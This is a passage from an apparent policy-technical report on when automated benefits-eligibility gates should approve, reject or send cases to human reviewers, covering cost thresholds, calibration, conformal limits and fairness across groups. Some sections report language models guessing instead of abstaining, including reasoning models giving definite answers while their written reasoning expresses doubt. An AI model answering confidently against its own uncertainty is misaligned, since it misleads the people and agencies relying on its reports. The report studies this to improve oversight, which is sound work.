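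*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that abstains first on the cases it would get wrong. The model in the example is 90.9% accurate overall, so with ideal abstention it could decide 90.9% of cases without error. When it actually decides 90% of cases, it still gets 5.7% wrong. A better model might close some of that gap, but not the part that comes from missing information. If the bank record doesn't show that a deposit was for a funeral, the agency has to ask what the deposit was for.

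A model may also be wrong about people unlike those in its training data, even if it gives them a confident score. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, add a penalty that encourages a model for intensive-care patients to abstain on unfamiliar cases. A model at a benefits gate could be trained the same way to abstain on, say, applicants with an unusual mix of jobs.

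### When staff numbers set the coverage

Many agencies will start from the number of reviewers they have. Pietraszek calculates the largest share of cases a model can abstain on by dividing the number that staff can process by the number that arrive. If staff can review 1,000 of 10,000 applications, the model can abstain on at most 10%.

The agency should send the 40% group to its reviewers. Without a review, the cheapest decision for that group is to accept everyone, at an expected cost of 240 per person. Accepting the 70% group has an expected cost of 120 per person, and rejecting the 10% group has one of 100. Reviewing those two groups too would cost 40,000 and avoid 220,000 in expected costs, so the agency should hire more reviewers if it can.

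Franc and colleagues prove that an operator gets the same kind of rule whether it sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The model decides cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and abstains on those above it. An agency that sets only a coverage target is therefore still choosing how much expected loss justifies a review.

### Letting the machine approve but not reject

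As *R* rises, *c*/*R* falls towards zero, until the gate never rejects anyone by itself. In this design, known as one-sided automation, the machine may approve a case but only a person may reject it. America's Medicaid renewal rule comes close, although people who don't return the state's form can still lose coverage. Some laws require a person to issue certain denials.

One-sided automation gives every eligible applicant a chance that a person will notice the model's mistake. In the example, staff would also have to review the 3,000 people in the 1% group, doubling their workload to 6,000 cases. The extra reviews would cost 60,000 and prevent 30 wrongful rejections, at 2,000 each. This is too expensive if a wrongful rejection costs 1,000, but worthwhile if it costs more than 2,000, as it might for someone who would otherwise go without medical treatment.

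The workload can be enormous in a large programme. Spending ten minutes on each of the 5.7 million applications for South Africa's relief grant that were not approved in March 2023 would take nearly 6,000 full-time staff.

The design does not by itself increase wrongful acceptances, because the acceptance threshold depends only on *c* and *A*. But an agency with a long queue may want to lower that threshold. If it approved the 70% group without review, it would save 20,000 in staff time but pay 300 ineligible people, at a cost of 120,000. Fraudsters may also learn what the machine approves and tailor their applications to it, so the agency should still check a sample of automatic approvals.

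Sending a case to a person helps only if someone looks at it. Staff could probably have released Blue Glacier's bid from quarantine, but nobody checked. A review after the contract is awarded is almost as bad for the bidder as no review.

Protecting existing recipients from a wrong data match also requires continuing their payments until someone has reviewed the case. In Britain's Child Benefit enquiries, HMRC staff made the final decisions, but they had already stopped the payments.

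One-sided automation can also be unfair when money or places are limited. If the machine approves straightforward applicants immediately, they may use up the budget before reviewers reach people with unusual records. Those people would miss out even though the machine rejected nobody. The agency could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for cases under review.

For some content, wrongly accepting a file is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it. A virus can spread through an agency's network, and an image of child abuse can reach thousands of people before a moderator sees it. If *A* is very high, it is sensible to reverse the design so that the machine may block a file but only a person may release it.

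Human review makes no sense for most web pages, because paying someone to read a page probably costs more than the page is worth. When *c* is greater than *R*, no page is worth reviewing just to avoid a wrongful rejection, although checking a sample can still improve the filter.

### Who sets the costs

*Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold for abstaining on a case "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that a system is badly built if its operator cannot adjust that threshold when the stakes change. A software supplier may know what a review costs, but it has no special knowledge of how much worse it is for an eligible family to go without food than for an ineligible family to receive a payment. That is a political judgement, so a minister or legislature should make it and publish the figures. An engineer who leaves the cut-off at 50% has made that judgement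 for them, perhaps without realising it.

An agency that bore only the cost of wrongful acceptances would set *R* at zero and reject everyone. Real agencies have legal duties and face appeals, so they bear some of the cost of wrongful rejections. If one in 25 wrongly rejected applicants appeals, and each appeal costs the agency 1,000, a wrongful rejection costs the agency 40 on average, although it costs society 1,000. The agency's rejection threshold is then 20/40, or 50%, while its acceptance threshold stays at 95%.

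| | Agency counts 40 per wrongful rejection | Agency counts the full 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects below | 50% | 2% |
| Eligible people rejected | 530 | 30 |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost to the agency | 73,200 | 93,200 |
| Cost to society | 582,000 | 122,000 |

The agency saves 20,000 by wrongly rejecting 500 more people, which costs society an extra 460,000. This can happen without anyone in the agency wanting it, because a manager who compared the two rules using the agency's own accounts would see a cheaper system with fewer reviews and no increase in wrongful payments.

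*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) describes the same trade-off in manufacturing. As the penalty for approving a poor production process rises, the approval rule rejects more good ones. HMRC's focus on finding ineligible Child Benefit claims created a similar incentive.

An agency may also overestimate *A*. A wrongful payment of 400 takes 400 from its budget, but the recipient gains the money, so society has not lost the full 400. The payment still does harm if it encourages fraud or makes people less willing to fund the programme. These effects are hard to measure, and an agency is likely to use 400 because that figure is already in its accounts.

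### Whether to price harm to people

Many people would object to putting a price on a family going hungry. Franc and colleagues note that even in purely technical work, the cost of abstaining can be hard to state when errors and abstentions have different units. Hunger is harder to express in money than staff time is.

The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a cost for each error. If a review costs 20 and an agency rejects everyone with less than a 10% chance of being eligible, it is acting as if a wrongful rejection costs 200. A single cut-off at 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, while one at 80% treats a wrongful acceptance as four times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Even if the agency refuses to state these costs, they still affect its applicants, who can't dispute them unless they are published.

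This reply is convincing, but an outsider who knows only the thresholds can't always tell exactly how heavily the agency weighs each error. Hu shows that different sets of costs can lead to the same thresholds once the cost of a review can differ between eligible and ineligible cases.

The objection is stronger against adding up the harms. Chow's rule minimises total harm, so it treats twelve people who each lose one monthly payment the same as one person who loses all twelve. Losing all twelve is probably much worse, because many people can get through a month without income but few can manage a year. An agency can allow for this by raising *R* for anyone whom the gate has recently rejected. If *R* rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the rejection threshold would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and a person would review a recently rejected applicant's case even if the model estimated only a 1% chance that she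 was eligible.

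## How far a model's confidence can be trusted

The rule for accepting, rejecting or abstaining works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, especially the low ones that lead to automatic rejection.

### Calibration and ranking

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted thing is true. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 applicants the same five probabilities as in the earlier example, and the agency then checks every file.

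| Stated probability of being eligible | Applicants | Eligible when checked | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| 98% | 4,000 | 3,680 | 92% |

Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only 4.6 percentage points, but the gaps at the top and bottom are costly because the gate decides those cases by itself. It wrongly rejects 150 people instead of 30 and wrongly accepts 320 instead of 80. With the same costs as before, the errors and reviews come to 338,000, whereas having staff review all 10,000 applications would cost 200,000.

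The model still ranks the groups correctly, since groups with higher predicted probabilities contain larger shares of eligible people. Neither good ranking nor good calibration guarantees the other. A model that gave every applicant a probability of 50.3%, the overall eligible share, would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to review.

The agency could correct the probabilities by replacing 1% with 5%, 98% with 92%, and so on. All five groups would then fall between the cut-offs of 2% and 95%, so the gate should abstain on everyone. The correction shows that the model is not good enough to decide any of these cases alone, but it does not make the model any better at telling applicants apart.

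To make this correction, the agency has to know how many people in the bottom group were eligible, but the gate normally rejects them without a check. An agency that checks only the people it accepts can discover that an estimate of 98% should be 92%, but not that an estimate of 1% should be 5%.

### The gap between a real model and an ideal one

Rabanser and Papernot identify five sources of the gap between real models and an ideal model, which abstains first on the cases it would get wrong. The table illustrates each source, using a benefits gate as the example.

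| Source of the gap | Example at a benefits gate | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not settle the answer | Two applicants have identical bank records, but only one was paid for work | Repeated or better labels, or new facts from the applicant |
| The model is too simple | It adds up wages but cannot represent an exception to the rule | A larger model, or training by a stronger one |
| The model ranks its own decisions badly | It is more confident in some wrong rejections than in correct ones | Combining several models, or training another to predict errors |
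| Too few checked cases | Staff set a cut-off using 100 files | More checked cases |
| Incomplete training or changed conditions | A factory closes and a new kind of applicant arrives | Better training, including methods designed for changed data |

Temperature scaling, a popular remedy, divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three image-recognition networks of different sizes, it consistently improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap to the ideal model. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed which cases the system was most confident about.

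When there are only two possible answers, as at an eligibility gate, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence. An agency that can review only its 1,000 least certain cases will therefore review the same 1,000 before and after scaling, and needs a model that ranks cases better. An agency that sets its cut-offs by the cost of errors also needs good calibration, because raising an applicant's estimated chance of being eligible from 1% to 5% can turn an automatic rejection into a review. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis counts every error equally, so it does not show how much calibration is worth when a wrongful rejection is more costly than a wrongful acceptance.

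They also describe a useful test of how well confidence scores rank decisions. An agency can train a second model to predict which decisions the first model will get wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's confidence scores do, the data contain warning signs that those scores don't reflect.

The five sources overlap, so an agency can't neatly assign a share of its errors to each. A larger model, for example, often improves both accuracy and ranking. But the agency can still use the list to avoid wasted effort, since a larger model won't fix a cut-off that staff set using too few files.

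### How language models express doubt

An ordinary classifier produces a score for every case. A language model produces text, so the operator has to choose how to measure its doubt. There are four common methods:

- The operator reads the model's token probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text, including the tokens for "eligible" and "ineligible".
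- The operator asks the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage.
- The operator runs the same case several times and counts how often the answers agree.
- The operator includes "cannot determine" among the permitted answers.

Token probabilities can be accurate, but later training may make them less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a model's stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks, although extra training can improve it.

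Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question is a good way to detect guesses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may give incompatible answers each time. The comparison does not expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. A gate that relied on agreement would have upheld the wrongful rejections that Claude Opus 4.6 repeated in every rerun by Simpson and colleagues.

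A form that accepts only "eligible" or "ineligible" removes the model's most direct way to abstain. Suppose an application lacks a payslip, and the model gives "cannot determine" a probability of 90%, "ineligible" 6% and "eligible" 4%. Software that permits only the last two answers will typically rescale their probabilities to 60% and 40%. The agency's records will show a rejection with 60% confidence, and nobody will know that the model had almost no basis for either answer. Adding a third option to the form takes little work, but it helps only if the model uses it at the right times.

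### Why language models guess

AbstentionBench tests this with 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out a necessary fact. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and used another language model to judge whether they abstained in each response. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

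No model did consistently well, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Questions with missing details, which most resemble an incomplete application, were among the hardest. On one medical dataset, the models almost never abstained when they should have.

AbstentionBench compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they came from, and found that abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. These models often made up the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could recognise internally that a problem had no solution but still fail to abstain. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model in AbstentionBench, so an operator should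 at least include one.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

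"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that should answer only when it is more than *t* confident should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is 3 points at 75% confidence and 9 at 90%. This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring. An agency that rejects only applicants with less than a 2% chance of being eligible needs more than 98% confidence in each rejection, which corresponds to a penalty of 49 points.

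In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

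| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer competing on accuracy alone would leave it out.

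Telling the models the penalty helped less than an agency would need. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. These results suggest they may not respond sensibly to a penalty of 49, as a gate would require.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of the models' guessing comes from such scores. AbstentionBench offers some evidence that they contribute. In one family of models with published intermediate versions, abstention got worse after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems.

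### Abstention in late-2026 models

Newer models guess less often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics, including law and health. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores zero, with the total scaled to a maximum of 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025.

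Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 43 with 67% of questions answered correctly, which implies that about 24% were answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' newer version without the questions that had become too easy, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67 with 79% correct, which implies about 12% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, compared with only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

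A low rate of this kind does not by itself make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably did not know most of the answers and declined nearly all of those questions. Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. Buyers would learn more by testing a model on their own past cases.

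Some tests give models an explicit way to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 language models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and made up a classification 33.6% of the time. The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model, so the same answer format can work well with one model and fail with another. But because every species was invented, a model that always answered "NA" would have scored 100%.

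Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* by writing two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. One version offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times. The last column below is an estimate from the published abstention and accuracy figures.

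| Model | Abstained, correct answer offered | Abstained, correct answer removed | Share correct when it answered the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | About 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | About 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | About 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | About 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | About 58% |

Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points. The increase was statistically clear only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

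Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false when the correct answer is on the list, which is a little harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain. ChatGPT Astra seems to have abstained on the right questions, since it was nearly always correct when it did answer. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half of the questions but was hardly more accurate on the rest than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which answered nearly everything. So a model that abstains often isn't necessarily abstaining on the right cases.

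Even ChatGPT Astra chose a wrong answer 26% of the time when no correct one was available. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them. The tests mostly measure what models remember, whereas an eligibility gate gives the model the rules and a file to read. An agency could copy the two-version design by removing a decisive document from some old files and counting how often the model then answers "cannot determine".

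### Applicants unlike the training data

A model that is well calibrated for last year's applicants can be badly wrong about this year's. Suppose a simple model was trained on people with up to four months of missing wage records. It gives someone with no missing months a 95% chance of being eligible, and each missing month lowers the odds by the same proportion, so that three months bring the chance down to 50%. The same formula gives a seasonal worker with eight missing months a chance of about 0.7%. The gate rejects her automatically, although the training data included no one with more than four missing months.

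The confidence formula measures only how far an applicant is from the dividing line, not how unfamiliar the case is. People with unusual records can be very far from that line, so they may receive some of the model's most confident decisions.

Rabanser and Papernot observed the effect with distorted photographs and with cancer images from a different hospital system. As the images became less like the training data, the models fell further short of ideal abstention, because the cases they were most confident about were no longer the easy ones. A new benefit rule or a recession could cause the same problem at an eligibility gate.

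The agency therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases, such as a rule that sends anyone with more than four missing months to a reviewer. The penalty that Feng and colleagues proposed for intensive-care models serves a similar purpose. Both work only when the system's data show that a case is unfamiliar.

Artificial test cases can help find a model's weak spots before real people are affected. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a language model's behaviour on invented concepts is a reliable guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. A benefits agency could go further by writing unusual but valid applications with known correct decisions and checking whether the model rejects them.

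### False records

A false record can mislead a model even when the applicant looks ordinary. If a database shows that she has a job, the model will probably reject her with high confidence, and it would be right about most people with that entry. Nothing in her file suggests that she lost the job six months ago. The British flight records that missed a parent's return by ferry misled staff in the same way.

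Whether calibration helps depends on where the agency gets its correct answers. Suppose the database lists 10,000 applicants as employed, but 300 of them have lost their jobs and are eligible. If investigators establish who is eligible in a sample of these cases, the model can learn that about 3% of such applicants are eligible. This is above the 2% cut-off, so the gate sends them all to reviewers. The reviews cost 200,000 and prevent 300 wrongful rejections, which would have cost 300,000.

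But if the agency treats the database as the truth, it records all 10,000 as ineligible. The model learns from the false entries to give them a near-zero probability of being eligible, and the calibration table shows a perfect match because it tests the model against the same entries.

Adding more models won't expose the error either, because they all read the same entry. A second database helps only if it does not copy from the first, so the agency may have to ask the applicant.

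A language model is unlikely to flag the entry unless prompted. Most models in AbstentionBench did poorly on questions with false assumptions, even though general knowledge could have exposed some of them. An employer's failure to report one person's departure is harder to catch because general knowledge would not reveal it.

### When abstention widens gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested how abstention affects different groups, using five image and text datasets. In each, the models could rely on a shortcut that worked for most cases but failed for a minority. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube when it classifies an X-ray. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

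On a task about pairs of sentences, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

This happens because abstention removes the least confident decisions, whether they are right or wrong. Each decision can be scored by its confidence, with a positive sign if it is correct and a negative sign if it is wrong, so uncertain decisions score near zero. In a simple model, each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

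| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Average position on the scale | 1 | −0.25 |
| Accuracy when the model decides everyone | 84% | 40% |
| Accuracy after it abstains between −1 and 1 | 96% | 32% |

In the minority group, the model's confident mistakes outnumber its confident correct decisions, so abstaining on the uncertain cases leaves a larger share of mistakes among the decisions that remain. The paper proves that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, abstention raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%. Even so, a group that starts above 50% can fall further behind other groups.

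A model's accuracy can fall below 50% for some groups even at a working eligibility gate, because the groups in this research combine a characteristic with the correct answer. Eligible seasonal workers are one such group. A model might judge seasonal workers correctly 90% of the time because most seasonal applicants are ineligible, yet reject most of the eligible ones. An agency would miss this if it compared accuracy for all seasonal and non-seasonal workers, so it has to compare eligible seasonal workers with eligible non-seasonal workers.

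The same researchers found a remedy that worked well in their tests. They trained models to reduce the average error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error overall. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires group labels in the training data. An agency that doesn't record ethnicity can't use it to protect ethnic minorities, and the method may also overlook groups that nobody thought to label, such as people with several small employers.

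Abstention can also make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a model that must decide every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups for both eligible and ineligible people. Later methods therefore try to balance abstention between groups. The paper criticizes these methods because they usually check only broad groups, so a method could treat men and women equally on average while failing older immigrant women.

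The paper's method uses evidence from a broader group when a small one has too little data, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent decision. This stops the system from abstaining on people merely because their group is small. At a benefits gate, however, it could bring back silent exclusion errors if the small group differs from the larger one. For example, a model that judged seasonal workers by the records of office staff could wrongly reject eligible workers.

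*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a gate that abstains when uncertain may send more of their cases to human reviewers. This can protect them from wrongful rejection, but they may wait longer for money that other applicants receive at once. An agency should therefore compare both errors and waiting times between groups.

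## Setting a limit on the share of eligible people rejected

A gate can limit the share of eligible people it rejects even if its model's probabilities are wrong. The agency collects cases it knows are eligible, scores them with the model, and then automatically rejects a new applicant only if they score lower than nearly all of those cases. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

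### Placing the cut-off

Let *a* be the highest wrongful-rejection rate that the agency will accept, and suppose that a higher score means a person looks more eligible.

1. The agency scores *n* people whom it knows to be eligible and whose cases did not help to train the model.
2. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest.
3. It calculates *k* = ⌊*a*(*n* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
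4. It takes the *k*-th lowest score as the cut-off and automatically rejects only people who score below it. If *k* is zero, it rejects nobody automatically.

The gate accepts everyone else or sends them to a reviewer. Researchers call the *n* people a calibration sample, although the method does not need calibrated probabilities.

The proof starts by adding a new eligible applicant to the sample, which makes *n* + 1 people. If they are exchangeable, meaning that they all come from the same population and their order carries no information, she is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The gate rejects her only if she is among the *k* lowest. The chance of that is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *a* because *k* is at most *a*(*n* + 1). Tied scores can only lower the chance of rejection, since the gate does not reject anyone who scores exactly at the cut-off.

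For a 2% limit and 999 known eligible people, *k* is 20. The gate rejects anyone who scores below the 20th lowest, which would include 19 people in the sample, or 1.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains this small margin as a correction for noise in estimating the true error rate from a sample. With 30 known eligible people, 2% of 31 rounds down to zero, so the gate is not allowed to reject anyone by itself. It needs at least 49 known eligible people to do so, and with exactly 49 it can reject only people who score below all of them.

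The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it works with any model. But Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a bad score makes the result useless. If the scores were random numbers, a gate with a 2% limit would reject 2% of eligible people and only 2% of ineligible ones.

### What a 2% limit changes

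The gate in the first worked example received 60,000 eligible and 40,000 ineligible applicants and wrongly rejected 3,000 people. A 2% limit cuts this to at most 1,200 on average. Because the limit lowers the cut-off, the gate also rejects fewer ineligible people automatically, about 32,300 instead of 36,000 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Reviewers would then receive about 5,500 more cases, a third of them eligible.

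The limit also protects applicants from the badly calibrated model in the previous section, which gave 3,000 people a 1% chance of being eligible when the true figure was 5%. Those people included about 3% of all eligible applicants. In a sample of 999 known eligible people, about 30 would score 1%, so the cut-off, which is the 20th lowest score, would also be 1%. Nobody scores below that, so the gate would send the whole group to reviewers. With the accurate model, only about six people in the sample would score 1%, so the cut-off would typically be the next score up, 10%, and the gate could still reject the bottom group.

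Rejecting at most 2% of eligible people is different from the earlier rule of rejecting anyone with less than a 2% chance of being eligible. In the bell-curve example, a person at the new cut-off has about a one-in-five chance of being eligible, so with the costs used earlier, reviewing her case would be well worth the money. An agency with reasonably good probabilities should therefore calculate both cut-offs and use whichever rejects fewer people. Either choice keeps the share of eligible people rejected within the 2% limit.

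The share of rejections that are wrong depends on how many ineligible people apply, but the limit does not. That share would be about 3.6% here and 18% if 90,000 of the 100,000 applicants were eligible.

### On average or with high confidence

The 2% limit holds on average over all the calibration samples the agency might have drawn. The agency has only one sample, and an unlucky one sets the cut-off too high. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives how much the result can vary between samples. For a gate with no tied scores, the true wrongful-rejection rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. With 999 people in the sample and a 2% limit, the rate falls between about 1.3% and 2.8% nine times out of ten, and it exceeds 2% almost half the time. With only 49 people and the same limit, there is an 8% chance that it exceeds 5%.

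Neyman-Pearson classification offers a stronger promise. It limits one kind of error and, within that limit, tries to make as few of the other kind as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed how to add such a limit to almost any model that produces a score. The agency chooses a second number, *d*, the risk it will accept that the true rate is above *a*. If the cut-off is the *m*-th lowest score, that risk is at most

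P(*X* ≤ *m* − 1), where *X* is binomial with *n* trials and probability *a*.

*X* is the number of people in the sample who belong to the lowest-scoring fraction *a* of all eligible people. If *X* is less than *m*, the *m*-th lowest score in the sample is too high. The agency picks the largest *m* that keeps the risk of this at or below *d*.

Tong and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of setting the cut-off so that the error rate in the sample is no more than 5%. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the true error rate was within the limit only about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

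The table compares the two kinds of limit in the worked example, using 999 known eligible people, *a* = 2% and *d* = 5%. The figures for ineligible people again assume bell curves.

| | Original gate | 2% on average | 2% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in the sample | None | 20th lowest | 13th lowest |
| Eligible people rejected, on average | 3,000 | 1,200 | 780 |
| Ineligible people rejected | 36,000 | About 32,300 | About 30,300 |
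| Chance that the true rate exceeds 2% | Certain | 47% | About 4% |
| Fewest known eligible people needed | None | 49 | 149 |

The stricter version sends reviewers about 2,400 more cases and prevents 420 more wrongful rejections. At 20 per review, preventing each of these rejections costs about 116, so a benefits agency that can find enough reviewers should prefer the stricter version. A regulator would probably prefer it too, because an agency that has promised only an average rate can blame a rate of 2.8% on an unlucky sample.

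*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes how conformal methods can also give a high-confidence guarantee. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends Neyman-Pearson limits to ordered categories. An agency that pays full, partial or no benefit could use it to limit how often people receive less than they should.

### Limiting harm instead of the number of errors

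Both methods count every wrongful rejection equally. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for limiting the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The loss could be the money that a wrongly rejected family goes without.

Suppose that this loss is never more than 1,000 and the agency wants it to average at most 20 per eligible applicant. For 999 known eligible people plus the next applicant, the total loss can be at most 20 × 1,000 = 20,000. The method reserves 1,000 of this in case the next applicant suffers the greatest possible loss. The agency therefore chooses the highest cut-off at which the known eligible people below it would lose no more than 19,000 in total. That allows 19 people below the cut-off if each would lose 1,000, as before, or 38 if each would lose 500.

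This guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration, the software missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In a test on everyday photographs with 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.52 points. Individual splits could therefore exceed the limit, but the results varied less with the larger calibration sample.

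The method does not work for the share of rejections that are wrong, because lowering the cut-off removes both correct and wrongful rejections and so can raise or lower that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount when a loss can both rise and fall as the setting changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some of these losses by requiring stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the chosen setting.

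A developer can also account for the limit while training the model. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that this cut false alarms in tumour images by 23–42% on average, with the same limits on missed tumour tissue. A similar gain at an eligibility gate would mean fewer reviews of ineligible people without more wrongful rejections.

### Separate limits for groups

A gate can meet a limit on the overall rate and still reject a large share of a small group. If seasonal workers make up 7% of eligible applicants, a gate that rejects 20% of them and 0.6% of everyone else still meets a 2% limit. To prevent this, the agency can apply the recipe to each group separately. The next table divides the same 999 people into three groups.

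| Group | Known eligible people | Cut-off | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employees | 899 | 18th lowest | 2.0% |
| Seasonal workers | 70 | Lowest | 1.4% |
| People with several small employers | 30 | No automatic rejection | 0% |

Small groups reduce coverage. If the overall cut-off would have rejected 1,000 applicants with several small employers, staff now have to review those cases, and coverage of the 100,000 applicants falls by one percentage point.

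An agency needs much more data when it combines characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 100 groups, which would need at least 4,900 known eligible people for limits that hold on average and 14,900 for limits that hold with 95% confidence. The agency can pool similar groups, but the limit then applies only to the pool as a whole.

Casacuberta and Kanade's *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* takes a different approach to overlapping groups. Its method starts with a model whose predictions are calibrated overall and accurate on average in many groups, and abstains unless a prediction is close to 0 or 1. The method also limits unnecessary abstention in each group. But its error limit for a group is the overall limit divided by the group's share of the population. If the overall limit is 2%, the limit is 40% for a group that makes up 5% of applicants and 100%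 for a group that makes up 2%, which gives the smaller group no protection.

*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines an error limit with a fairness requirement across groups, which addresses disparities that separate limits allow. For example, a gate could reject 0.1% of eligible people in one group and 2% in another while meeting a 2% limit for each.

### Why the limit is no promise to an individual

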